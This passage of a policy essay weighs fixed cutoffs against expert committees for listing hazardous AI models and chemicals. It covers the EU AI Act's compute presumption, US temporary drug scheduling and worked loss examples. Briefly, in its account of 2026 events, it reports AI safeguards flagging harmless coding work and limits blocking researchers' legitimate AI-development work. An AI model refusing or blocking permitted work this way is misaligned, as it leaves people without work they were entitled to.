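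After two weeks the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The models returned the next day with added limits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. These included a new classifier to screen requests, which flagged harmless coding work more often than before.

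It is unclear whether the suspension was a false listing. Anthropic reported that government testers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. If the old ones were that strong, the suspension probably did more harm than good. But the government restored general access only once a new safeguard was ready, which might mean that officials had found a real gap. Either way, although the state could reverse its decision in 18 days, cyberdefenders could not recover the two weeks they spent without Mythos 5.

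Anthropic took longer to relax its precautions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms or lab results. On September 1 the company announced changes that would give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). One founder told Axios that his customers had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

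The June settings may have been reasonable despite these reductions. Nobody had much experience with the model yet, and a company that thinks missing a hazard is far worse than blocking a harmless question should start by blocking too much. It should then remove the excess quickly, as Anthropic did in two or three months. A treaty conference that meets every three years, like that of CITES, could easily take ten times as long.

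### Three views of the costs

People who worry more about missed hazards than false listings often point to irreversible harm. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping AI safeguards to stay ahead of its rivals, arguing that the lead won't last and that a race without safeguards endangers everyone. If Abiri is right, the common fear that false listings give rivals an advantage is a weaker objection than it seems. Some developers also accept delay. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record in October 2026 partly by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months.

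Others worry more about false listings. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that strict compute thresholds may hold back large, low-risk models for climate research, materials science and public health. Like Newsom, they think a small model can be more dangerous than a large one, so they would look at a system's training data and intended use rather than its compute. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June order, arguing that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness would, if applied to every company, stop nearly all new releases of advanced models.

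Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had also complained about losing work because of limits Anthropic placed on using Fable 5 to develop other advanced AI models. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to make the limits visible to users, but warned that they might catch more harmless requests for a while.

Adam Thierer gave an older, more sweeping version of this view in 2016. He wrote that governments should permit new technologies by default and deal with any problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that the technologies will do serious harm. This is reasonable for a model on a company's own servers, where problems can still be dealt with later, but much less convincing for a model whose weights anyone can download.

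A third group wants controls to follow evidence. Bommasani and colleagues ask for policy that balances benefits against material risks. They count simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes that Britain create a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. Anthropic partly belongs in this group, since it accepted in its June 2026 protest that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

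If this group accepts only observed harm as evidence, every listing will be late. If a worrying test result is enough, the policy may be nearly as cautious as Abiri would like. A standard between these two can be hard to apply. With the June order, the government and the company disagreed about whether a single demonstration showed anything important.

### When the costs can be compared

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, puts these positions into one model. The model divides the expected cost of wrongly blocking a technology by the expected cost of wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the technology if this ratio is low enough, allow it if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor if the ratio falls in between.

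How low the ratio must be before the regulator blocks a technology depends on how well the science can distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, there is no reason to wait for more research, and the regulator should block the technology whenever the ratio is below one. This is the same as the earlier test for listing a chemical, p > F/(F + M), where p is the probability of hazard, F is the cost of a false listing and M is the cost of a missed hazard.

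The model works only if people will trade one error off against the other. The most extreme form of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until science shows that it will do no damage, which in effect treats M as infinite. The threshold F/(F + M) is then zero, so the slightest chance of harm justifies a ban. Kaivanto describes a 2019 publication by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, as the opposite extreme. It urged policymakers not to let speculative concerns hold back concrete benefits. If F is infinite, the threshold is one, and only certainty of harm would justify a control.

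Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly identify these costs for general-purpose AI models, because the models have too many uses. Listing one capability at a time should help, since each capability has fewer uses. But it doesn't solve the problem for cybersecurity, where the ability that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps a defender fix it.

### Do high stakes favour standards?

Bodansky, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that the case for standards is particularly strong when the stakes are high, because legal errors then have worse consequences. His main example is the law of war. A rule against bombing chemical factories would often be right, but it would be wrong for a factory of great military importance or one whose destruction would cause little pollution. Military officials therefore prefer general principles that let a commander consider all the facts.

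The example with 200 candidates can test this argument. Let h be the harm that an uncontrolled hazard does each year, and let each false listing count as a loss of 1 unit. The cutoff misses four hazards for ten years and makes 27 false listings, so its loss is 27 + 40h. The committee misses two hazards for ten years and makes nine false listings. If it deliberates for two years, the 18 hazards it catches also stay uncontrolled for that time, so its loss is 9 + 20h + 36h, or 9 + 56h.

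When h is 1, the committee does slightly better, as before. If the stakes rise tenfold for both kinds of error, so do both losses, and the choice matters more but the same form is still better. If only the harm from hazards rises tenfold, the cutoff loses 427 and the committee 569. The two losses are equal when 18 = 16h, so the cutoff does better once h is above about 1.1.

Bodansky's argument works for the commander because a commander's judgment takes effect at once. A committee with no delay would lose only 9 + 20h, less than the cutoff at any level of harm, and its advantage would grow as h rose. High stakes favour the more accurate method only if it also decides quickly enough, because they make delay more harmful as well.

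The result also depends on the loss from a false listing. If that loss is F instead of 1, the tie comes at h = 1.125F. Suppose the loss of 1 unit builds up evenly over ten years and states reliably lift false listings after two. F then falls to 0.2, and the cutoff is better at any h above 0.225. Being able to correct false listings is therefore an argument for a crude cutoff, but the argument weakens the longer those listings stay in place.

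### Speed against drift

For very severe hazards, false listings hardly affect the comparison. The cutoff's loss is about 40h and the committee's is 20h plus 18h for each year of delay, so the two are equal when the delay is about 1.1 years. A committee that takes longer does worse than the cutoff, unless interim controls apply until it decides.

That result assumes that the cutoff goes on catching 80% of hazards. If drift reduces the share to 50%, as more efficient training might do to a compute threshold, the cutoff misses ten hazards and loses 27 + 100h. A committee with a two-year delay then wins again, however severe the hazards are. (Drift could also change the number of false listings, which the example holds at 27.)

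Every ten percentage points that the cutoff loses gives the committee about 1.1 more years.

| Share of hazards the cutoff catches | Delay at which the committee ties, for severe hazards |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 years |
| 70% | 2.2 years |
| 60% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 4.4 years |

The same calculation can start from the committee's speed. A committee that needed 32 months, as the Stockholm committee did for chlorpyrifos, would do better than any cutoff that caught less than 66% of severe hazards. One that finished in eleven weeks, like METR at Anthropic, would do better than any that caught less than about 88%. So for severe hazards, the better form depends mainly on how fast the committee decides and how fast the cutoff drifts, and a government can't choose between them knowing only that the stakes are high.

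Haste is one of two changes that make the comparison less favorable to the committee. If the committee cut its delay to a year but as a result caught only 85% of hazards and cleared only 85% of harmless candidates, it would miss three hazards and make 27 false listings. Its loss would be 27 + 47h, more than under the original cutoff. The June order came faster than any treaty committee could act, and the dispute over its evidence suggests that acting quickly can mean relying on weaker evidence.

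The other is the release of weights during the review. If developers publish the weights of three of the 18 hazardous models before a two-year review ends, and listing can no longer prevent any of the harm, those three continue to do harm for the remaining eight years. That adds 24h to the committee's loss, which becomes 9 + 80h. The original cutoff then has the lower loss at any h above 0.45. A drifted cutoff with a loss of 27 + 100h would still have a higher loss than the committee.

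### Correlated errors, deterrence and trust

The arithmetic treats each error as separate, but AI models share training methods, so one blind spot could cause many of them to be missed together. A cutoff that always misses four of 20 hazards has the same average as one that has a 20% chance of missing all 20 and otherwise misses none. The second cutoff is much worse if a society can cope with four uncontrolled hazards but not with 20. Committees can have the same problem when all their members rely on the same tests.

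The example also assumes that developers don't react to the criterion. In practice, some might hold a capability back while a committee is still deciding whether to list it. If developers did this for half of the 18 hazards the committee eventually catches, the harm from a two-year delay would fall from 36h to 18h. The committee's loss would then be 9 + 38h, which is lower than the original cutoff's loss at any level of harm. But an unclear criterion might also deter harmless work, and nobody would record that as a false listing.

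Trust is harder to quantify. Case-by-case judgment depends on developers letting outsiders test their models, which they may stop doing. For the first time, in September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of testing before a new release (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). A committee without access would be slower or less accurate, and perhaps both.

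The public can lose trust too. In Kaivanto's model, people who no longer believe the science act as though it couldn't distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones. If they also distrust the regulators, each group relies on its own estimate of how much harm each kind of error does, so those who fear missed hazards want a ban and those who fear lost benefits want none. A few conspicuous false listings could push people toward this distrust, and so could one serious attack with a model the committee was still reviewing.

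## Designs that combine a cutoff with judgment

A fixed cutoff allows quick decisions but becomes less accurate over time. A committee may be more accurate, but hazards remain uncontrolled while it deliberates. A law can combine the two by using a cutoff for the initial decision and leaving later decisions to people. Governments can do this in several ways.

| Design | What triggers it | Who decides | How fast | How it fails |
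|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then judgment | An item crosses a number | A committee, after tests | Controls wait for the review | Nobody examines hazards below the number |
| Rebuttable presumption | An item crosses a number | An agency, if the producer objects | Controls start at once | The agency accepts weak arguments or never rules on good ones |
| Power to list below the cutoff | An agency's concern or an expert alert | The agency | As slow as any other judgment | The agency seldom uses the power |
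| Interim controls | A nomination or an emergency | An official first, a committee later | Days or weeks | The controls become permanent, or lapse too soon |
| Updated cutoff | A date, or evidence of drift | A formula or an agency | Automatic with a formula, otherwise months or years | The formula is wrong, or the agency doesn't act |
| Expiring listing | A date | The body that must renew it | Years | Renewal becomes routine, or a hazard drops off the list |

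### A filter before the judgment

The simplest design uses a cutoff only to select items for review. Heim and Koessler, for example, propose using training compute as a first filter. In Transformer's version, governments would set the threshold just above the largest existing models and raise it whenever a new generation proved harmless.

Raising the threshold makes sense if dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models. But smaller models may acquire the same capabilities later, as training becomes more efficient, and nobody would test those models. Transformer deliberately did not address that problem.

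The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to decide which models count as "general-purpose" under the AI Act. The Commission concluded that a precise list of the capabilities such a model must have isn't feasible, so it treats two conditions as an indication only. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 operations, and it must be able to generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech meets both conditions but falls outside the definition if it can do little else. A smaller model can fall inside if it is unusually versatile. People can therefore correct errors in both directions, as long as somebody notices them.

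### The presumption at 10^25

The AI Act's stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. *Article 51*, a European Commission page that reproduces the law as it stood in July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. The model can have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission can designate it as equivalent.

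The first test is a standard, and a developer would struggle to apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. The Act therefore adds a rule under which a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities.

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 2.3 × 10^25 operations. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so the guidelines expect the company to estimate the total before the main training run. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep counting operations, because the Commission treats any further work the company does on the model as part of the same model. A company therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping at 9 × 10^24 operations and finishing the training under another name.

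When the company notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to describe the model's design and training. The Commission then asks whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a capable model, although they count towards the company's duty to reduce the risk. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the company a draft decision and hear its reply.

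The company must carry out all the duties in the meantime. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which sets out the procedure, contains no deadline for the decision, so any delay keeps the company under those duties for longer. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the company learns of the decision. The company must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

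### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Act's Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, tells it to consider seven things:

- the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use
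- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The sixth criterion has its own presumption, that a model has a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Apart from this, the annex gives no weights, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment. Diver's complaint about unweighted lists of factors applies here, since a developer can read all seven criteria and still not know what the Commission will decide. The Commission offers a little guidance in its answers to common questions, where it advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

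The duties for a designated model start only when its provider learns of the decision. A slow review therefore leaves the public unprotected by those duties when a hazardous model is below the threshold, but does the public no harm when the model is above it, because the duties already apply. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

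### What the EU has done so far

The Commission has had little time to use these powers. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

On August 24, 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By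 October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Neither the requests nor the warning was a designation, so they are little evidence of how the Commission would weigh the seven criteria.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 with a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment seems to have left the presumption and the designation procedure alone, since the Commission's website marks amended passages and shows none in Articles 51 and 52. It mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment and policing. (The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to May 29. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts the Parliament's vote in June.)

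The postponement shows that a law can be delayed for a long time when its second stage depends on experts finishing their work. Companies were supposed to have technical standards explaining how to comply, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rules will now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028. Raposo considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels only gained time.

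### Temporary listing in American drug law

The US Controlled Substances Act has a faster procedure for emergencies. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can temporarily place a drug in Schedule I, the strictest list, to avoid an "imminent hazard to public safety". It considers only three of the eight factors that apply to a permanent listing: the history and pattern of abuse, the extent of the abuse, and the risk to public health. It must first publish a notice, inform the health secretary and wait at least 30 days. The listing lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year if it has begun the permanent procedure.

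| | EU presumption for AI models | US temporary drug listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^25 operations | The DEA finds an imminent hazard |
| Who has to make the case | The provider, to escape the duties | The DEA, to impose the controls |
| When controls start | When the model meets the condition | At least 30 days after the notice |
| Deadline for a final decision | None | Two years, or three with an extension |
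| If nobody decides | The duties continue | The listing lapses |

The last row probably shows the most important difference. The American deadline protects producers from an endless review, but it can also free a dangerous drug from control because officials were too busy to finish the review in time. Congress avoided this for the fentanyl relatives by repeatedly extending their temporary listing by statute, so it lasted more than seven years instead of the intended two.

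The notice period can be useful even though it delays listing. In August 2016, the DEA announced that it would temporarily list two compounds in kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or to ease opioid withdrawal. It withdrew the notice about six weeks later after a public outcry. The withdrawal may have prevented a false listing, or it may have shown that popular drugs are harder to list.

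The UN's 1961 drug convention also lets its commission ask states to control a substance provisionally until the commission decides whether to list it. These controls have no fixed period, so they are closer to the EU's than to those of the US.

### Keeping the number and the list current

Interim controls don't help if the cutoff that triggers them is out of date. Lawmakers could write a formula to lower it automatically. For example, if they expected efficiency to double every nine months, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to about 1.6 × 10^24 after two years. If efficiency actually rose sixfold a year, a model that once took 10^25 operations would take only 2.8 × 10^23, and the threshold would be almost six times too high, compared with 36 times if it had been left unchanged.

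The EU relies on a decision by the Commission instead. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This is far easier than changing a number in the Stockholm Convention, where every state must agree. Even so, the threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026.

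It is unclear whether the cutoff should rise or fall. Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the European Commission says in other guidance that updates are meant to keep singling out the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the cutoff as those models get larger. The legal test has the same ambiguity, because the guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and do not tie "high-impact capabilities" to any fixed level.

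Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations two years from now. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the model would be as capable as one that takes about 7 × 10^26 today. Its developer might still escape the classification by showing that the model was well behind the leaders, even if it could do something that had caused alarm in 2026. The Commission might then designate it because of its impact. But a treaty meant to control a particular dangerous capability should probably define that capability directly, since the danger doesn't disappear when better models arrive.

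Agencies may also fail to use their power to update rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) describes the "ossification" of rulemaking, in which procedures become so demanding that agencies avoid changing their rules and issue informal guidance instead. The European Commission, for example, changed its proposed compute figure for general-purpose models after a one-month consultation, which was easy because the guidelines aren't binding on providers. Dickinson would rather leave new technologies to general law, such as liability for harm, which courts adapt case by case. That could work for harms a court can compensate, but it is poorly suited to hazards that cause irreversible harm.

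An expiry date reverses the default, so an item leaves the list unless someone acts to keep it. Under the Stockholm Convention, a state's registered exemption for a listed chemical normally ends after five years unless the conference extends it, so countries have to justify continued use. The listing itself has no end date, which seems right for persistent pollutants because their properties don't change. An expiry date would suit AI capabilities better, since defences may improve or a capability may become so common that controls achieve nothing.

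### The 200 candidates with two stages

The earlier example can show how much a combined design might help. Suppose that a wide filter catches 19 of the 20 hazards and also flags 72 of the 180 harmless candidates. Interim controls apply at once to every flagged item and stop all harm from it. After two years, a committee decides on each flagged item with the same accuracy as before.

Each harmless item under control costs 0.1 unit a year, which adds up to the usual 1 unit over ten years. A hazard does h units of harm for each year it is uncontrolled. The loss then has four parts:

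- Interim controls on harmless items cost 72 × 0.1 × 2 = 14.4 units.
- The committee wrongly lists 5% of the 72, or 3.6 items, for the remaining eight years. That costs 3.6 × 0.8, or about 2.9 units.
- The hazard that the filter misses does harm for ten years, or 10h.
- The committee wrongly releases 10% of the 19 hazards, or 1.9, which do harm for eight years. That adds 15.2h.

The total is about 17 + 25h, or 42 when h is 1. The committee has to review only 91 candidates instead of 200.

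| Design | Loss | At h = 1 | At h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cutoff | 27 + 40h | 67 | 427 |
| Committee alone, two-year delay | 9 + 56h | 65 | 569 |
| Filter and interim controls, then judgment after two years | 17 + 25h | 42 | 269 |
| Same filter, but the review never finishes and controls continue | 72 + 10h | 82 | 172 |
| Same filter, but controls lapse after two years with no decision | 14 + 162h | 176 | 1,634 |
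| Combined design, but the filter has drifted and catches only 10 hazards | 17 + 108h | 125 | 1,097 |

The combined design does better than either alternative for two reasons. Many false alarms from the filter are tolerable if they last only two years, and the committee can take its time because the hazards are already under control. Each extra year of review adds about 5 units to the loss when h is 1, compared with 18 for the committee alone.

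### When the second stage doesn't help

The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which may not be true, but some overlap would add little to the loss. If all nine harmless items that the committee would wrongly list are among the 72, the loss rises by only about 4 units. If the committee would also have missed the hazard that the filter misses, the combined loss falls, because the committee then wrongly releases only one other hazard.

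The combined design has a serious problem if the committee has little evidence besides the proxy the filter used. A committee that knows only how much compute each model took may confirm everything the filter flagged, including all 72 harmless items. The loss would then be 72 + 10h, or 82 when h is 1. If the committee still catches 90% of the hazards it reviews, the combined design beats the committee alone only when the committee clears more than about 56% of the flagged harmless items. The second stage therefore needs its own evidence, such as tests of what a model can do.

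The advantage over the committee also disappears once interim controls cost about 0.26 units a year for each harmless item, a little over two and a half times the assumed figure. Costs could easily reach that level if the interim control is a complete ban and the final listing would have contained exemptions. The American suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted only 18 days, but a two-year suspension could have destroyed the products.

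Cheaper controls may protect people less. If they stop only half the harm during the review, the loss at h = 1 rises to about 61, not much below the committee's 65. The EU's interim duties probably fall in this range, since a provider must assess and reduce risks but can usually keep selling the model.

If the review never finishes, the wide filter becomes a permanent cutoff. This is the worst of the first four designs in the table when h is 1, but the best when h is 10, because nearly every hazard stays under control. Letting the controls lapse is much worse in both cases. For severe hazards, interim controls should therefore continue until somebody decides, even though officials then have less reason to hurry. A government could give them some reason to hurry by publishing how long each review has been pending.

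Drift is harder to fix because the committee never sees the models below the threshold. If more efficient training put half the hazards below it, the combined design would lose 125, almost as much as a simple cutoff with the same fault. The EU's power to designate smaller models is meant for this situation, but it works only if somebody looks for them. Reviewing a random sample of models below the threshold could reveal drift before the missed models did much damage.

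### A separate command for every case

Some legal scholars expect technology to make these combinations unnecessary. Casey and Niblett's *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015) predicts a new form of law, the micro-directive. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a catalogue of simple commands for every possible situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive only the command that applied, which would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the circumstances as a standard. For example, a driver might see a speed limit adjusted for the rain, the traffic and her own record.

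Applied to hazard lists, this would remove most of the costs in Kaplow's comparison. A developer could describe a planned model and learn immediately whether and how it could be released, without hiring lawyers or waiting for a committee. The system could also reassess each redesign, so changing a product just to get below a cutoff would no longer work.

However, a machine can predict hazards only if it has learned from cases with known outcomes. Chemistry has few of these, and the deep learning model for persistent chemicals learned mostly from examples that an older cutoff had selected. Catastrophic misuse of AI has even fewer. The machine would also need figures for the harm done by a false listing and by a missed hazard. Governments disagree about those figures, and a precise command could hide the fact that someone had chosen them.

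Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, object to micro-directives altogether. They argue that micro-directives would replace law with "technological management", because law governs through general rules that people can understand and officials can defend with reasons. They accept that general rules are over- and under-inclusive and that the lines could often be drawn elsewhere. In their view, though, a stream of commands from a pattern-matching system violates two principles. Private agency requires a state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. Public agency requires a community to act through officials who can give reasons for what they do and take responsibility for it. Endicott and Yeung would still allow such systems for tasks that don't need general rules or human decisions.

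The first principle seems less pressing when the subject is a chemical company or an AI developer, since nobody's personal freedom depends on whether a company gets its answer from a table or a machine. The second is more serious, because a government that has to close a factory will want to know why, and "the system predicted it" would not persuade its parliament or the other member states. A listing committee could still use predictions, which are a better filter than a single number, to decide what to review first, and then give its own reasons for each listing.

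### Whether exceptions turn a rule back into a standard

An older objection to combined designs is that the cutoff may not settle which items are listed if producers can rebut it and an agency can list items below it. A company would have to predict the agency's judgment, as it would under an open criterion, and also file a notification. Because the Commission can accept or reject each rebuttal, the 10^25 cutoff could end up determining only which companies must notify.

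Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as a matter of degree, which suggests an answer. A presumption settles part of the law's content in advance, and people can act on that part. In the example with 40 developers, suppose that five contest their classification and the other 35 follow the cutoff. If each of the 35 saves the $30,000 it would have spent on predicting a committee's judgment, they save about $1 million in total. The savings remain even if exceptions are possible, as long as exceptions are rare enough for most companies to ignore.

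The philosopher Frederick Schauer argues in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule can give way in extreme cases and still be a rule, provided that defeating it takes more than an ordinary balance of reasons. Suppose that a committee with an open criterion would list anything more than 50% likely to be hazardous. Under a presumptive rule, it lists everything above the cutoff unless the producer shows that the probability is below 10%. An item above the cutoff with a 30% probability would stay off the list under the open criterion but go on it under the presumptive rule. Even with its exception, the rule changes the result for every item above the cutoff with a probability between 10% and 50%.

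If the committee began to accept weaker arguments, the 10% might rise towards 50%, and the rule would gradually stop making a difference. In *The Convergence of Rules and Standards* (2003), Schauer argues that people tend to soften rules with exceptions as they apply them, and to harden standards into rules. The EU's requirement that arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question should slow the softening, but only if the Commission keeps applying it strictly after the first sympathetic case.
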